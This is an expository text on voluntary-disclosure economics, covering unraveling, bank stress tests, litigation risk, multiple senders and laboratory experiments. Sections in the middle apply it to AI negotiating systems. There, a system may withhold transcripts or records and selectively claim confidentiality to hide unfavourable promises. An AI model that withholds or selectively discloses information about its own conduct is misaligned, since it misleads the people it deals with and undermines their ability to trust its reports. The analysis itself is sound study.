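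Suppose asset values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $p$ is 0.6, and $c$ is 0.1. The test is equally likely to be off by any amount up to 0.2 in either direction, so no bad bank can score above 0.8. A bank worth 0.96 has only a 10% chance of scoring below 0.8, so banks worth more than 0.96 stay silent. Once investors realize that some silent banks are excellent, a score of 0.762 is enough to persuade them to stay. This lower pass mark leads banks worth more than 0.922 to stay silent too, which lowers the pass mark again. The process ends with all banks worth more than about 0.82 silent, and only those between 0.6 and 0.82 disclosing.

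Quigley and Walther call this reverse unraveling, because each good bank that stays silent makes silence look better, so more banks stay silent. A small improvement in the public test can leave investors with much less information from the banks. In the example, if the test's maximum error is just above 0.222, there is still an equilibrium in which every good bank discloses, but if the error is slightly smaller, at least the top 15% of banks stay silent in every equilibrium.

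The result needs some cost of disclosure, however small, because a good bank would otherwise have no reason to stay silent and risk an unlucky score. The bank must also decide whether to disclose before it sees its score. If it could wait, an excellent bank with a bad score would then prove its quality, and investors would again conclude that silent banks were bad. Quigley and Walther argue that banks often can't wait, because investors react quickly and documents take time to prepare and audit. If tests are so noisy that any bank could get any score, full disclosure is always an equilibrium, because investors who are certain that silent banks are bad won't change their minds after a good score. But a less open equilibrium can also exist, and Quigley and Walther argue that it is more plausible.

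Regulators may even want banks to be silent. In the 2017 draft of *Inside and Outside Information* (2024), the silence of strong banks protects weak ones from runs because investors can't fully tell them apart. In the published version, the best policy aims for "public speech and private silence".

In the numerical example, 23% of the silent banks are among the very best. Before deciding what a bank's silence means, an investor should find out whether it expected a test, how accurate the test was, and whether the bank could still have responded after seeing its score.

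Outside news may also be false. *With a Grain of Salt* (Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman, 2023) adds rumours to Dye's model. In the earlier case, 90% of managers have evidence and disclose anything above 0.240. If a rumour about the firm's value will come out after they decide, and it is equally likely to be true or pure noise, the threshold rises to about 0.27, because a manager with middling news can stay silent and rely on the rumour instead.

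A better rumour can lower the price of a silent firm. If the rumoured value is just under 0.27, investors give the rumour a 74% chance of being true, since a manager who knew of such a value would have withheld it. If it is just over 0.27, they give the rumour only a 23% chance, because most managers with that value would have disclosed it. The price therefore falls from 0.263 to 0.248 as the rumoured value rises past the disclosure threshold of 0.27. Outside praise removes suspicion of a silent sender only if the receiver has good reason to trust its source.

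### The threat of a lawsuit

A concealment cost is something a sender loses by withholding information, such as a penalty for hiding bad news. In 2012 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay \$3 billion in a case that involved withheld information about the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia. Such penalties give firms a reason to announce bad news before anyone else finds it, but Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, point out that expecting firms to do so also gives them a reason to hide it. If investors expect every troubled firm to come forward, they will take silence as proof that a firm is healthy and pay full price for its shares. A troubled firm can then get that price by staying silent.

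The problem is resolved if troubled firms come forward only some of the time. A simplified version of the model shows how. A healthy firm is worth 1 and a troubled one 0, so the share price $p$ equals the chance that the firm is healthy. The manager earns $p$ a year. Each year a healthy firm has a 20% risk of running into permanent trouble, which only the manager sees. If he hides it, outsiders discover it at a rate of 0.3 a year, and he then pays an expected penalty of 2. Concealment therefore earns him $p$ a year at an expected cost of $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$. This version also assumes that proving good news is too expensive to be worthwhile for healthy firms.

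The price of a silent firm starts at 1. Managers hide any trouble at first, and the price drifts down as investors grow less sure of the firm. After about four years it reaches 0.6, where managers of troubled firms do equally well by hiding or confessing. From then on they confess at random, at a rate of 0.2 a year. If they confessed faster, silence would be more reassuring and the price would rise above 0.6, so they would all prefer to hide, while at a slower rate the price would fall below 0.6 and they would all prefer to confess. At 0.2 a year, continued silence reassures investors just enough to offset the risk of new trouble, and the price stays at 0.6.

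Healthy firms benefit from troubled firms' fear of the penalty for hiding bad news. Without that penalty, troubled firms would never disclose bad news, and the price of a silent firm would drift towards a third unless healthy firms paid to prove themselves. Marinovic and Varas find that a healthy firm stays silent when investors undervalue it moderately, and pays for proof only when they undervalue it severely. The threat of litigation therefore makes firms less likely to disclose good news as well as more likely to disclose bad news.

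In the simplified version, a penalty above 3.33 would end all concealment, because hiding would lose money even at a price of 1. But when discovery depends on whistle-blowers who investigate for a reward, Marinovic and Varas find that some concealment remains however large the penalty. If nobody concealed anything, whistle-blowers would have nothing to find and would stop looking. To take comfort from silence, a receiver therefore has to know how likely discovery is and how much the person who decides to stay silent would lose if discovered.

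People can also disclose bad news more readily than good news without any threat of punishment. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), a buyer orders goods from a supplier whose costs may be higher or lower than she has ever considered. A supplier with unexpectedly high costs tells her, because otherwise he gets no order. One with unexpectedly low costs says nothing, because if he told her, she would work out exactly what his costs were and leave him no profit. She can't infer this good news from his silence, because it hasn't occurred to her that costs could be so low.

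### Evidence that reflects on the sender

Sometimes a sender withholds a fact because of what sharing it would suggest about him. *Self-Censorship of Hard Information* (Orzach, 2025) describes a social scientist who can show a university dean verifiable findings about affirmative action. He may share the dean's goals or be biased towards a different policy, but either way he wants her to think he is unbiased.

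Suppose half of such scientists are unbiased. Suppose also that 40% of the unbiased scientists come across a certain kind of finding, compared with 80% of the biased ones, who are keener to look for it. If everyone shared what they found, sharing would lower the chance that a scientist is unbiased from 50% to 33%, and silence would raise it to 75%. If they care enough about their reputations, both kinds keep the finding to themselves. In one of Orzach's examples, they stay silent even though both kinds of scientist and the dean would want the dean to act on the finding.

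Orzach finds that committing in advance can solve the problem. If a scientist chooses a disclosure rule before seeing the data, and the dean can observe that choice, both biased and unbiased scientists will promise to report everything, provided they care enough about their reputations. The dean would assume that anyone who chose another rule was biased. The commitment has to be binding, so a journal or research sponsor may need to enforce it.

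Fear of disagreement can have a similar effect. *Disliking to disagree* (Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann, 2026) finds that a sender who dislikes perceived disagreement with the receiver discloses only part of what he knows, and tends to confirm the expectations of whichever of the two is more confident. To distinguish such silence from an attempt to mislead, a receiver would need to know both what the evidence would reveal about the facts and what the sender thinks it would reveal about himself.

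### An AI that withholds on principle

Suppose an AI system negotiates sales for a supplier, and a buyer asks what the system has promised other customers. The system can read the transcripts and nobody has ordered it to keep them secret, but it declines to answer because those customers spoke in confidence. A system trying to hide its promises could give the same answer.

Suppose half of such systems have something to hide and always decline. The others decline only if the earlier customers asked for confidentiality. If 80% of customers ask for it, the chance that a system has something to hide rises from 50% to 56% after a refusal. If only 5% do, it rises to 95%. The buyer can't tell from the refusal how many customers ask for confidentiality, but she could ask some of them. She could also ask them to release the system from its promise. If they agreed and it still refused, their privacy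 would no longer explain the refusal.

A system that withholds information on principle should do so whether or not the facts make it look good. In *The kind of silence*, Gietzmann and Ostaszewski distinguish a "candid" firm, which discloses everything, from a "sparing" one, which discloses only values above a threshold. An AI that shows only the transcripts that make it look good and claims confidentiality for the rest is following a sparing rule, so the buyer should be suspicious of what it withholds. A record of staying silent when disclosure would have won it a sale would be much better evidence of principle.

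The rule is also more credible if the buyer could read it before anyone knew what the transcripts would contain, as with Orzach's scientist. The developer or the supplier would normally have to publish it. If the system mentions the rule only after she asks, she learns much less from it, because a system with something to hide could invent the same rule.

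## Whether one AI's openness makes another's refusal damning

A company choosing an AI system to negotiate with its suppliers asks two candidates, A and B, to prove how reliably they have kept past agreements. A shows its record and B declines. Should the company think worse of B's record than it would have if nobody had asked A?

A's openness makes B's refusal damning if the company learns something unfavourable about B from A's disclosure. A may have shown that a system like B can prove its reliability, or that it can do so with little burden. If A and B share their training, A's record may also be evidence about B's reliability. Otherwise, B's refusal means what it did before. Separately, B may be more or less willing to disclose if it expects A to be open.

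Suppose each system holds its own record and decides whether to show it. If the developers decide instead, the same reasoning applies to them, and the refusal is evidence about what B's developer knows. As before, types are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

### What A's disclosure shows about B's options

In Dye's model, the receiver doesn't know whether the sender has evidence. If the company first thinks there is an even chance that B has a record to show, its estimate of a silent B is 0.414. If A's disclosure convinces the company that nine in ten such systems have a record, the estimate falls to 0.240. A smaller loss from disclosure has a similar effect. If B certainly has a record but would lose 0.3 by showing it, the company's estimate of a silent B is 0.3. If A shows that the loss is only 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.1.

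Kartik and colleagues prove a lemma that explains the first of these changes. For any disclosure threshold the receiver expects, her estimate of a silent sender falls as the sender becomes more likely to have evidence. If the company still expects B to disclose only above 0.414, its estimate of a silent B drops to 0.269. This lower estimate makes silence less attractive to B, so B would disclose somewhat worse records too, and the estimate settles at 0.240.

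One disclosure rarely justifies so large a revision. Suppose the company thinks it equally likely that 90% of systems can prove their reliability or that only 10% can. A's disclosure is nine times as likely in the first situation, so the company should raise the chance that B has a record from 50% to 82%. Its estimate for a silent B is then 0.298. If a third system also discloses, the estimate falls to 0.249. It can't fall below 0.240 however many others disclose, because even in the first situation one system in ten can't prove its reliability. If A had stayed silent too, the company would have had slightly more reason to excuse B, and its estimate would have been 0.443.

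Dye and Sridharan (1995), in *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*, proposed a theory of this kind for firms. When Citibank announced how many of its Third World loans were in default, other banks followed with similar announcements. Waste management companies did the same after Chambers Development wrote off some of its waste disposal arrangements. In the model, firms may disclose in either of two periods. If one firm has information, the others probably have some too, but knowing what one firm learned doesn't help predict what another learned. The more firms disclose in the first period, the more investors suspect that the silent firms are hiding bad news, so more of the silent firms disclose in the second.

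The content of the early disclosures makes no difference to this mechanism. That seems doubtful for the banks, since one bank's losses on Third World loans were surely evidence about other banks' losses. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2014) point out in *Multi-firm voluntary disclosures for correlated operations* that Dye and Sridharan acknowledged that their model leaves out such common effects.

The content of a disclosure can also matter because the company learns more about the cost of disclosure from a mediocre result than from an excellent one. Suppose that A and B both certainly have records and face the same cost, which the company thinks is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. The silence belief is then 0.283, as in the earlier random-cost example based on the model of Bertomeu and colleagues. If A discloses a 0.5, its cost must be 0, because at a cost of 0.4 only types above 0.683 would disclose.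 The company now knows that B's cost is also 0, and its estimate of a silent B falls to 0. If A discloses a 0.9, the company learns nothing about the cost, because A would have disclosed that result in either case.

A's record might also show directly whether B has one, for instance if it includes a joint project that both systems logged. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (1999) studies a related case, in which investors sometimes learn whether a firm has received information, and finds that the firm's disclosure threshold is lower when investors are more likely to learn this.

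### When the first discloser is exploited

A's openness can also excuse B's refusal. Suppose a supplier reads A's record, works out the worst terms A will accept, and from then on offers A only those terms. If everyone had thought disclosure cost 0.1 and it now appears from A's experience to cost 0.3, the estimate of a silent B rises from 0.1 to 0.3. At a cost of 0.5 or more, no system would disclose, and the company would learn nothing from a refusal.

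Such an episode teaches the company two things at once, that systems like B have records and that showing them is expensive. To combine the two models, let $p$ be the chance that B has a record, $q = 1 - p$, $c$ the disclosure cost and $y$ the silence belief. B then discloses above the threshold $t = y + c$, and the company's errors about silent systems cancel when

$$q\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - y\right) = p\,t\left(y - \tfrac{t}{2}\right).$$

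Suppose the company started with $p = 0.5$ and assumed that disclosure had no cost, so its silence belief was 0.414. After A's disclosure and its consequences, the company believes that $p = 0.9$ and $c = 0.3$, which lowers its silence belief to 0.351. B's refusal is therefore worse news than it was at first, though better than if A had come to no harm, in which case the silence belief would have been 0.240. The refusal would be better news than it was at first only if the cost turned out to be above about 0.39.

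The company will misjudge B if it doesn't know what happened to A. Suppose B certainly has a record and knows that disclosure costs 0.3, while the company still believes the cost is 0.1 and rates silent systems at 0.1. Systems in B's position will then disclose only if disclosure would earn them a rating above 0.4, and the silent ones will average 0.2, twice the company's estimate.

What happened to A is a weaker excuse for B's refusal if B could show its reliability without revealing the terms it would accept. Clifton notes that agents will often have reason to disclose part of their information when they wouldn't disclose all of it, but that limiting the disclosure may be difficult. The company could ask B for a redacted record. If B refuses that too, and redaction is known to work, fear of what happened to A no longer explains much of its refusal.

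### Systems that share their training

If A and B were built on the same base model, A's record is evidence about B before B has answered. Suppose the company can infer from it which half of the scale B is in, and there is a 90% chance that B has a record. If A did well, B is between 0.5 and 1, and the silence belief is 0.620. If A did badly, B is between 0 and 0.5, and the silence belief is 0.120. Without A's record, it would be 0.240.

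A silent B therefore looks much better after a good record from A and worse after a bad one, but the refusal doesn't account for all of this. If the company had never asked B, it would have estimated B at 0.75 after a good record and 0.25 after a bad one. The refusal lowers either estimate by 0.130. Without A's record, it would have lowered the estimate by 0.260, because B would have had a wider range of results to hide.

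In this example, B is silent 32% of the time regardless of A's record. In *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2010) prove a general version of this for a firm that can disclose only after some public news about its market. Bad news makes the firm more willing to disclose any given result, but it also makes good results rarer. The two effects cancel, so the firm is as likely to disclose after bad news as after good news.

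B's refusal can reveal less beyond what A has disclosed when the two systems are more closely related. If A and B run on identical weights, A's disclosure covers everything that depends on the weights alone, so B's silence can only concern what differs between them, such as their instructions or what each has done since its release. Two systems from the same developer may have similar abilities but treat suppliers quite differently, and then A's record is weak evidence of B's reliability. Columbia Law School's blog on corporate law describes the same kind of spillover among firms, in which one firm's disclosure affects the share price of an economically related firm.

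A's report deserves less weight if A could have embellished it. *Sequential Reporting Bias* (Aghamolla, Guttman and Petrov, 2022) models related firms that report one after another and can distort their reports. The first firm always distorts more than it would if all the firms reported at the same time.

Finally, suppose that A and B are unrelated and that the company already knew how likely B was to have a record and what showing it would cost. The silence belief is then 0.240 whether or not A discloses, so the contrast with A isn't evidence against B, even if it makes B look secretive.

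### Whether A's openness draws B out

B's decision may depend on what it expects A to reveal. Kartik and colleagues study senders who report on the same question. For example, A and B might both want a regulator to believe that a training method is safe. As in Dye's model, each sender has evidence with some probability. Given the true answer, one sender's evidence is independent of another's. The senders decide at the same time whether to disclose.

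The argument starts with how B expects A's evidence to affect the regulator. Suppose that B, given its own evidence, thinks the method is 60% likely to be safe, while the regulator thinks 40%. If A's report were going to reveal the truth, B would see a 60% chance of the regulator becoming certain that the method is safe and a 40% chance of her becoming certain that it is unsafe. B would therefore expect her belief to average 60%, whatever she thought beforehand. If the report were worthless, she would stay at 40%. If it were informative but not conclusive, B would expect it to move her, on average, part of the way towards B's own belief. Kartik and colleagues proved this in earlier work and call it "information validates the prior".

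If B discloses its evidence, the regulator adopts B's belief, and B expects that A's statements will not change that belief on average. A's openness therefore matters to B only if B stays silent, and its effect depends on the costs.

With no costs, B's belief at the threshold equals the regulator's belief when B stays silent, so B doesn't expect A to shift that belief in either direction. B therefore behaves as it would if A didn't exist.

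When disclosure has a cost and B is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, B must be more optimistic than the regulator would be after B's silence. Otherwise disclosure wouldn't be worth its cost. B therefore expects A's evidence to move the regulator's belief in B's favour even if B stays silent, which makes B less willing to disclose.

A concealment cost has the opposite effect. It can include penalties, damage to reputation or a person's discomfort at hiding something. Kartik and colleagues mention Honda, which US regulators fined \$70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. A sender who conceals despite such a cost must gain from the regulator's ignorance, so his own belief is less favourable than the one she forms when he is silent. He expects A's evidence to move her towards the bad news he is hiding. That makes concealment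 worth less to him, so he discloses more.

Suppose, for example, that B has evidence with probability 0.9, the beliefs it could reach from that evidence are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and another source will reveal the truth half the time. A sender in the model never knows the truth for certain, as this source does, but Kartik and colleagues say their analysis covers outside sources too. The silence belief below is the regulator's belief after B's silence and before she hears from the other source.

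| | No cost | Disclosure cost of 0.1 | Concealment cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's threshold, alone | 0.240 | 0.354 | 0.154 |
| Silence belief, alone | 0.240 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| B's threshold, with the other source | 0.240 | 0.493 | 0.093 |
| Silence belief, with the other source | 0.240 | 0.293 | 0.293 |

Take a B at 0.354 in the middle column. On its own, it gets 0.254 from disclosing, after the cost, and 0.254 from silence. With the other source, it expects silence to bring the regulator halfway from 0.254 to 0.354, which gives it 0.304, so it stays silent. In general, if the other source reveals the truth with probability $r$, B's threshold $t$ and the silence belief $y$ satisfy

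$$t - y = \frac{c}{1 - r},$$

where a negative $c$ is a concealment cost. A source that reveals the truth half the time thus has the same effect on B as doubling the cost.

The last row of the table goes against the idea that A's openness makes B's refusal damning. If the costs and B's chance of having evidence stay the same, a more informative A makes B's silence less damning under either kind of cost, and makes no difference when there is no cost. The belief about B after silence is lowest at the no-cost threshold, as in Dye's model, and a more informative A moves B's threshold further from that point.

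The two costs also differ in how many silent senders are hiding something: 76% under the disclosure cost, compared with 58% under the concealment cost, even though B on its own has the same silence belief, 0.254, in both cases. An AI system can't pay a fine, so its nearest equivalent to a concealment cost is probably retraining or removal if someone discovers what it hid. Its developer can face an ordinary penalty. A receiver who wants to know which column of the table applies has to ask who decided to stay silent and what that party stood to lose.

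### Adding a sender can leave the receiver worse off

Under a concealment cost, the receiver always gains from another sender, who brings evidence and makes the first more forthcoming. If disclosure is costly instead, the first sender may disclose less when another is present, and that loss can outweigh the evidence the second one brings.

In one of Kartik and colleagues' examples, a sender has evidence 80% of the time, the evidence can lead him to a belief of 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1, and disclosure costs 0.36. When there is one sender and he wants the receiver to hold a high belief, he discloses both the 0.7 and the 1 in the receiver's best equilibrium, and her average squared error is 0.1864. If she adds a second sender who wants her to hold a low belief, each sender discloses only his most favourable result, and her error rises to 0.19. The loss is small, but one might have expected a clear gain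 from hearing both sides. Raising the cost to 0.38 allows an equilibrium in which she does as well as she did with one sender.

The result depends on the senders having separate pieces of evidence. Suppose instead that the only evidence A or B could have is the same log of a joint project, and that each has it with probability 0.5. If both want the receiver's estimate to be high and disclosure is free, they act like one sender who has the log with probability 0.75. The disclosure threshold falls from 0.414 to 0.333, so each discloses more than it would alone. If one wants a high estimate and the other a low one, each discloses less than it would alone. When both are silent, the receiver must allow for the possibility that the other side is hiding the log, so silence is safer for each of them.

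If A reports before B decides, B faces an ordinary one-sender problem in which the receiver starts with the beliefs she formed from A's report. When there is a disclosure cost, A discloses less than B because A expects B to supply evidence later.

### When each system reports on itself

The company in the opening example asks A and B about themselves, not about a common question. If their reliability is unrelated and the company judges each on its own merits, A's disclosures can change how the company interprets B's silence only by informing it about B's evidence and disclosure costs, so the effects in the table disappear. If the two systems are related, similar effects should return. A reliable B with high disclosure costs could hope that A's good record will reassure the company about both systems. Kartik and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, though, and the effects needn't cancel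 exactly when disclosure is free.

Competition is another way A's disclosure can affect what B's silence reveals. Suppose the company will hire only one of the two, that B has a record with probability 0.9, and that A has proved a reliability of 0.7. If B's reliability is below 0.7, it gains nothing by disclosing, because it would lose to A anyway. If such systems stay silent and only those above 0.7 disclose, the company should expect a silent B to have a reliability of 0.371 instead of 0.240, because A's record has given B an innocent reason to say nothing. The company can choose A without knowing why B refused, but it would be unfair to B to tell other customers that the refusal is a sign of unreliability.

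### Waiting for the other to report

B may be able to wait for A's report before deciding whether to disclose. Suppose B can prove a reliability of 0.5, and observers currently estimate 0.45 if it stays silent. A is about to publish its record. If the record is good, observers will raise their estimate for a silent B to 0.7, and if it is bad, they will lower it to 0.2. While B waits, its estimate is briefly 0.05 lower than if it had disclosed. It can then stay silent after a good report and be rated 0.7, or show its own record after a bad one and be rated 0.5.

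Acharya and colleagues analyse this choice for a firm awaiting public news, which could be another firm's announcement. Because waiting is valuable, firms disclose less before the news. If they know when it will come, disclosures almost stop just beforehand, in what Acharya and colleagues call an "information blackout". If the date is random, there may be no blackout. Bad news then leads some of the waiting firms to disclose immediately, while good news makes disclosure less likely, both immediately and later. This pattern appears only if firms could have disclosed before the news, because otherwise the two effects of bad news cancel, as above.

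System A's admission of a failure should prompt related systems to disclose their own records, while a clean record from A may encourage them to stay quiet. System B's silence just before A's scheduled report is weak evidence against B, because B would also wait if its record were fairly good.

This theory and Dye and Sridharan's make different predictions. If disclosures cluster only because firms tend to get information together, as Dye and Sridharan propose, good news should cluster as much as bad. Acharya and colleagues cite Tse and Tucker (2007), which found that earnings warnings cluster within industries, that firms issue them sooner when market conditions are poor, and that good news shows no such clustering. For earnings, at least, this favours the explanation based on related values.

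Gietzmann and Ostaszewski consider many firms that report simultaneously, and with differing accuracy, on conditions in their shared industry. They find a "bandwagon effect", in which the presence of other firms raises every firm's disclosure threshold, because any of the others might release good news that benefits all. A second effect lowers the thresholds of firms whose information is less accurate than average. Some firms may therefore disclose more than they would alone, and others less. However, they define equilibrium in an unusual way, checking each firm's choice at its threshold while assuming that every other firm discloses a result exactly at its own threshold.

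Firms may also copy each other. Brown (2005) found behaviour consistent with herding in companies' forecasts of their capital spending, and considered whether managers were treating other firms' disclosure decisions as information or protecting their reputation with investors. *Organizational Herding in Advertising Spending Disclosures* reports that after a 1994 rule made it voluntary to disclose advertising spending, US firms followed others in the same strategic group, and followed similar peers more than the leading firms. If AI developers behave the same way, a developer that refuses when its closest peers have disclosed is departing from the usual pattern, which calls for an explanation. But a developer that refuses along with its peers may only be copying them, even if the best-known company in the industry has opened its records.

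## Experiments with human senders and receivers

When a firm stays silent, outsiders can rarely tell whether it had nothing to disclose, feared the cost of disclosure, or copied its peers. Experimenters can rule these reasons out in a laboratory by giving the sender a fact, letting the sender prove it at no cost, and telling the receiver that the sender has it. They can then observe whether people reason as the theorem assumes. In the simplest games, senders reason fairly well and receivers are too trusting, but the result depends on what the sender is hiding and how quickly receivers discover their mistakes.

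### The secret-number game

Jin and colleagues published the final version of their experiment in 2021. At a Harvard Business School laboratory, 324 people, mostly undergraduates, played 45 rounds each. In every round, a computer paired them at random and drew a number from 1 to 5, all equally likely. Only the sender saw the number, and chose "report" or "skip". A report was always true, and a skip left the receiver's message area blank. Participants were told that a blank could only mean the sender had chosen not to report. The receiver then guessed the number in steps of one half.

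If the number was $b$ and the guess was $a$, the players earned

$$\text{receiver: } 110 - 20\,|b - a|^{1.4}, \qquad \text{sender: } 110 - 20\,(5 - a)^{1.4}.$$

A receiver who guessed exactly right earned 110 points. A sender earned 110 if the receiver guessed 5, earned 17 for a guess of 2, and lost 29 for a guess of 1. Participants could read these payoffs from a table, so they didn't need the formulas.

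Some people kept the same role throughout and got no feedback after each round. Others switched roles at random, also without feedback. A third group switched roles and learned after each round the number, whether the sender had reported it, what the receiver had guessed and how much they themselves had earned.

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
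|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 114 | 120 | 90 |
| Share of 1s reported | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Share of 2s reported | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Share of 3s reported | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Share of 4s reported | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Share of 5s reported | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average guess after silence | 2.243 | 2.283 | 1.897 |
| Average number behind silence | 1.734 | 1.802 | 1.680 |

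In theory, senders should report every number from 2 upwards, and receivers should guess 1 after silence. Across all the sessions, senders reported 11.0% of 1s, 44.5% of 2s, over 80% of 3s and over 90% of 4s and 5s. Unraveling was therefore incomplete, mainly because senders withheld more than half of the 2s.

### Where the mistake lies

Receivers were partly right to guess above 1. In the fixed-role sessions, the reporting rates imply that 49% of silent senders had a 1, 35% had a 2 and 16% had something higher. The best guess was 1.5, which would have earned a receiver about 95 points on average. Following the theorem and always guessing 1 would have earned about 92, while treating silence as uninformative and guessing 3 would have earned about 75. But receivers guessed about half a point too high, averaging 2.243 when the true average was 1.734.

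After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked participants what they thought the others had done. In the fixed-role sessions, senders estimated the average guess after silence at 2.273, which was almost exactly right. Over 85% of senders' choices fitted their own estimates: they reported numbers above the guess they expected and hid numbers below it. Receivers were less accurate. They thought senders had reported about 27% of 2s, when the true figure was 42%, and they also underestimated how often senders reported 3s. Receivers with these beliefs would overestimate how many of the numbers senders hid were middling, and those who believed this more strongly also guessed higher. Participants weren't paid for accurate answers to these questions, so the percentages may be rough.

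The people who switched roles made the same error when they were receivers, misjudging senders even though they had been senders themselves and had predicted receivers well. Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver's task is harder because it requires hypothetical thinking. The receiver has to imagine what a sender with each possible number would have done, whereas a sender only has to predict one guess.

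Because receivers guessed too high after silence, hiding a 1 gained the sender roughly 50 points. Hiding a 2 made less difference, since receivers guessed 2.243 on average after silence and 2.203 when shown a 2, which some overestimated even though they could see it. That may be why senders split almost evenly over whether to reveal 2s. About one in five senders with a 3 hid it, which was also a mistake.

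Receivers might have guessed high out of kindness or confusion, so Jin and colleagues estimated both from rounds in which the receiver could see the number. In the fixed-role sessions, about 11% of guesses looked random and about 3% looked generous. These rates were far too low to explain the guesses after silence, but the model fit closely when it also allowed for naivety, the belief that a silent sender is equally likely to have any number. The estimated weight on this belief in these sessions could be anything from 4% to 59%, because a guess in half units is compatible with many beliefs. Most individuals were close to fully naive or not naive at all, so the average guess probably describes few of them well.

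When Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten for one extra decision, receivers still lost about the same share of their potential earnings. The researchers also ran sessions with 212 people at New York University, where receivers overestimated silent senders by 0.448, compared with 0.481 in the matching sessions at Harvard. Twenty-six of the New York participants then guessed again with a computer as the sender, which ruled out kindness to the other player as a motive. Their guesses rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. If the rise was real, receivers had been guessing low to punish silent senders, and they believed the senders' numbers were even higher than they guessed.

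### What feedback changes

With feedback, the average guess after silence fell from 2.190 in the first fifteen rounds to 1.495 in the last fifteen. The true average of the unreported numbers fell from 1.895 to 1.464, so by the end receivers' guesses were almost exactly right on average. Senders responded by reporting more of their 2s. In the fixed-role sessions without feedback, the average guess fell only from 2.325 to 2.180 while the true average fell from 1.811 to 1.590, so the error grew slightly.

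Receivers who had just learned that they had guessed too high tended to guess lower the next time. They seem to have improved their guesses by trial and error, without correcting their beliefs about senders. At the end of the feedback sessions they still thought that senders had reported only 32% of 2s, when the true figure was 50%.

After 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues also showed everyone in the changing-role sessions how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number, which is enough to calculate the average withheld number. Participants then played five more rounds. Neither their guesses nor their reporting changed significantly, and if anything, guesses after silence rose. Five rounds is a short test, but the result suggests that receivers may learn less from statistics on who stays silent than from a few costly mistakes of their own.

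### Vague reports and longer chains

If receivers learn a number without the reasoning behind it, they may have to start again when the game changes. Li and Schipper (2020), *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games*, provides some evidence of this. In that experiment, senders could make vague but true reports, and the number of quality levels varied. Jin and colleagues report that participants had trouble applying what they had learned with one set of levels to another.

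Otherwise, Li and Schipper's participants did rather well and behaved as though they were reasoning several steps ahead. The vague reports may partly explain this, because a receiver who reads "at least 3" has an obvious reason to ask why the sender didn't write "at least 4", while a blank screen prompts no particular question. This is only a guess, since the two experiments also differed in other ways.

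Li and Schipper found little difference in how well people did with more levels, even though in theory more levels mean more steps of reasoning before unraveling is complete. Jin and colleagues also found little difference when they ran the game with ten secret numbers instead of five and 84 new participants. Senders reported 13% of 1s, 41% of 3s and 98% of 10s. After silence, receivers guessed 3.419 on average, when the true average was 2.616. Relative to the length of the scale, that error of 0.803 is slightly smaller than the error with five numbers.

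The number of reasoning steps did matter in a 2015 experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann. Several workers competed in a labour market by deciding whether to reveal their productivity. A computer with a fixed strategy played the employer, so no receiver could be naive. Some workers still hid information that they should have revealed, and workers were less likely to reveal when their decision required more steps of reasoning.

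The difference probably lies in what the sender has to predict. In the secret-number game, he has to predict only the average guess after silence, and he can get that roughly right without working through the chain. In the labour market, a less productive worker gains from revealing only if the more productive workers reveal, so he has to predict their choices, which depend on what they expect of others. Unraveling can therefore fail because senders doubt one another, even if receivers are not naive.

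### Disclosure in auctions

In earlier experiments, as Jin and colleagues describe them, a seller decided whether to disclose an asset's quality to buyers, who then competed for it in an auction. Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) found that both the prices and the quality of undisclosed items unraveled, much as the theorem predicts.

One likely reason is that a buyer who wins an undisclosed item learns what it is worth, which is the kind of direct feedback that corrected receivers in the secret-number game. But buyers' beliefs are hard to infer from auction prices. If the highest bidder pays his own bid, the most optimistic buyer sets the price, which helps silent sellers. Bidders also have a reason to offer less than they think an item is worth, which hurts those sellers. A price close to the theoretical one could come from these two effects cancelling out.

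King and Wallin (1991) and Dickhaut, Ledyard, Mukherji and Sapra (2003) added the possibility that the seller doesn't know the quality. Dye's model predicts some silence in that case even when everybody reasons perfectly, so incomplete disclosure in these markets isn't a sign of naivety, unlike in the secret-number game.

### Hiding one's own conduct

In all these games, chance determines the sender's type. But Kirchsteiger, Lenaerts and Suchon (2024), in *Voluntary versus mandatory information disclosure in the sequential prisoner's dilemma*, studied people who could hide their own past behaviour. A first mover chose between a safe payment and a game of trust. If she played, she chose to cooperate or defect, and then a second mover chose between the same two actions. Both earned more from mutual cooperation than from the safe payment, but the second mover was strongly tempted to exploit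 a partner who trusted him. The 386 participants kept their roles for 30 periods and changed partners each time.

In some sessions the first mover knew nothing about her partner. In others she saw how often he had cooperated before, either automatically (compulsory disclosure) or only if he chose to show it (voluntary disclosure). Both players cooperated in 11.0% of games without disclosure, 26.4% with compulsory disclosure and 23.6% with voluntary disclosure. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

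First movers were suspicious of silence from the earliest periods. When disclosure was voluntary, they cooperated 45.6% of the time if they saw a record and about 19% of the time if they didn't. This comparison overstates the effect of silence, because the records that people choose to show are better than average. A fairer benchmark comes from sessions in which disclosure was compulsory but one record in ten failed to arrive by chance. First movers who saw no record in those sessions cooperated 27.3% of the time, close to the 28.9% in sessions without any records. First movers therefore cooperated about eight percentage points less often when the second mover had probably chosen to be silent than when the record was missing by chance.

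Some second movers stayed silent even though their records were not the worst. In the voluntary sessions without lost records, second movers disclosed 62% of the time, and those who stayed silent still repaid cooperation 35% of the time. First movers cooperated with silent partners 19.1% of the time, but 28% of the time with partners whose visible record was between 30% and 40%. If anything, first movers were too suspicious of silence, though Kirchsteiger and colleagues consider them well calibrated overall.

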